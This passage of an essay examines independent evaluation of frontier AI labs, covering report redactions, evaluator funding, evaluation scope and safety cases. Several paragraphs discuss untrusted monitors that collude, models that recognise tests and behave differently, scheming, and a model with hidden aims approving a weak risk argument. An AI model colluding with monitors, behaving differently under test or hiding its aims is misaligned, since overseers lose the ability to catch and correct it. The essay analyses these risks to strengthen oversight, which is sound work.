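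Redactions cause a similar conflict after the work is finished. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. That report was separate from the embedded team's work. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

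A developer could say the same about its monitors, with some justification, because a published list of their weak points would help an attacker. But readers then have to trust the testers' judgement without seeing how they reached it, so it matters more who the testers are and who they answer to.

### Who chooses the evaluators and pays them

Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it relies on donations. Accenture, which Anthropic also named as an evaluator, is a consulting firm, and such firms usually earn their income from client fees. If an AI company pays a consulting firm directly, the firm has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if no single contract is large enough to make the firm dependent.

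An evaluator that refuses payment still has a reason to please AI companies, because it loses access if none of them invite it back. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which worried outside experts who spoke to Reuters, the source of CNA's story. Reuters also reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

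So far, companies have chosen their own embedded evaluators. The Gujarat experiment, in which plants no longer chose or paid their own pollution auditors, suggests that a common fund could pay evaluators and assign them to companies. But AI evaluation needs rare skills, and a randomly assigned team might not understand the system. A company may also have good grounds for refusing an evaluator that handles secrets carelessly.

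The scope of an evaluation matters as much as its funding. If a company asks evaluators only whether a model can do something dangerous, they may never test whether its monitors would catch the model doing it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This gives outsiders a clear target and makes it harder for a company to offer vague reassurance, but it also lets the company shape the test by choosing what to claim. For example, a company might claim that its two monitors catch 94% of harmful actions on average, and an evaluator could confirm this without testing what happens when one of them colludes. Evaluators therefore need the right to examine what the claims leave out.

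Before the October announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would especially help with monitoring, because staff who review flags every day probably know which ones they tend to skip.

Even with good terms of access, six people don't have time to read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. He would still rather have the six than none. They could make better use of their time by choosing some of the records they read at random, without telling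 the company which. This would find widespread problems much more reliably than a single hidden one.

### Why test results need an argument

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and other dangerous products have since adopted them. AI companies and government researchers have begun to write them for advanced models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that many of these AI safety cases leave out much of the method used in other industries.

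Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. Developers test the finished system, find no serious problem and argue that it is safe. Aerospace engineers, they point out, call a plane safe because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A proper safety case starts early in development and changes with the system until the developer retires it.

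Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The same gap appears in tests of monitors. Suppose a red team tries 100 attacks and the monitors catch them all. To conclude that the monitors would also catch the monitored model, a developer has to argue three things that the test result doesn't support by itself: that the red team was at least as good at attacking as the model, that it tried the kinds of harm the trusted monitor judges worst, and that neither the model nor the monitors have changed since.

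Safety engineers usually begin by listing hazards, the possible sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others and record what remains. A named person or body, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept it. In a combined monitor, the chance that the untrusted monitor colludes would be an obvious hazard to list. The developer could reduce that chance by choosing a monitor from another model family, and limit the damage by reserving some human reviews for actions that only the trusted monitor flagged. The risk owner would then have to accept responsibility for the harmful actions that neither measure stops.

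Deciding how much risk to accept is harder. If a model could cause human extinction, the harm is so large that no risk seems small enough. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, a developer may stop when the burden of reducing risk further would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement.

That requires estimating how much each improvement helps, and for monitors the estimate depends on whether one plans for the average or the worst case. A developer who looked only at the average could spend the whole budget on a better untrusted monitor and conclude that it had done everything practicable, even though that monitor adds nothing if it colludes.

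Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and has warned that writing safety cases can harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues take this as a criticism of current AI safety cases. Safety engineers have long called this danger "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm a decision already made. A company that writes its own safety case under pressure to release a model has an obvious reason to produce such a document.

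The comparison with aircraft also has limits that a better document can't remove. Engineers know which design choices make an engine less likely to fail, but nobody yet knows which training choices reliably prevent scheming. Evidence of careful development may therefore be less informative about a language model than about an engine. But relying on test results alone is also riskier, because a model, unlike an engine, may recognise a test and behave differently. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for such systems, and AI has few agreed standards for a reviewer to check a safety case against.

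Anthropic's August report already covers more than tests of the finished model. It includes claims about how Anthropic trained its models and what it learned from earlier ones, and it describes a review that takes place before a model is used internally. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment. If Claude had hidden aims, it would have a reason to approve a weak argument, so its approval should count for little. Any flaw it points out is still worth checking, for the same reason that a developer should keep using an untrusted monitor's flags.
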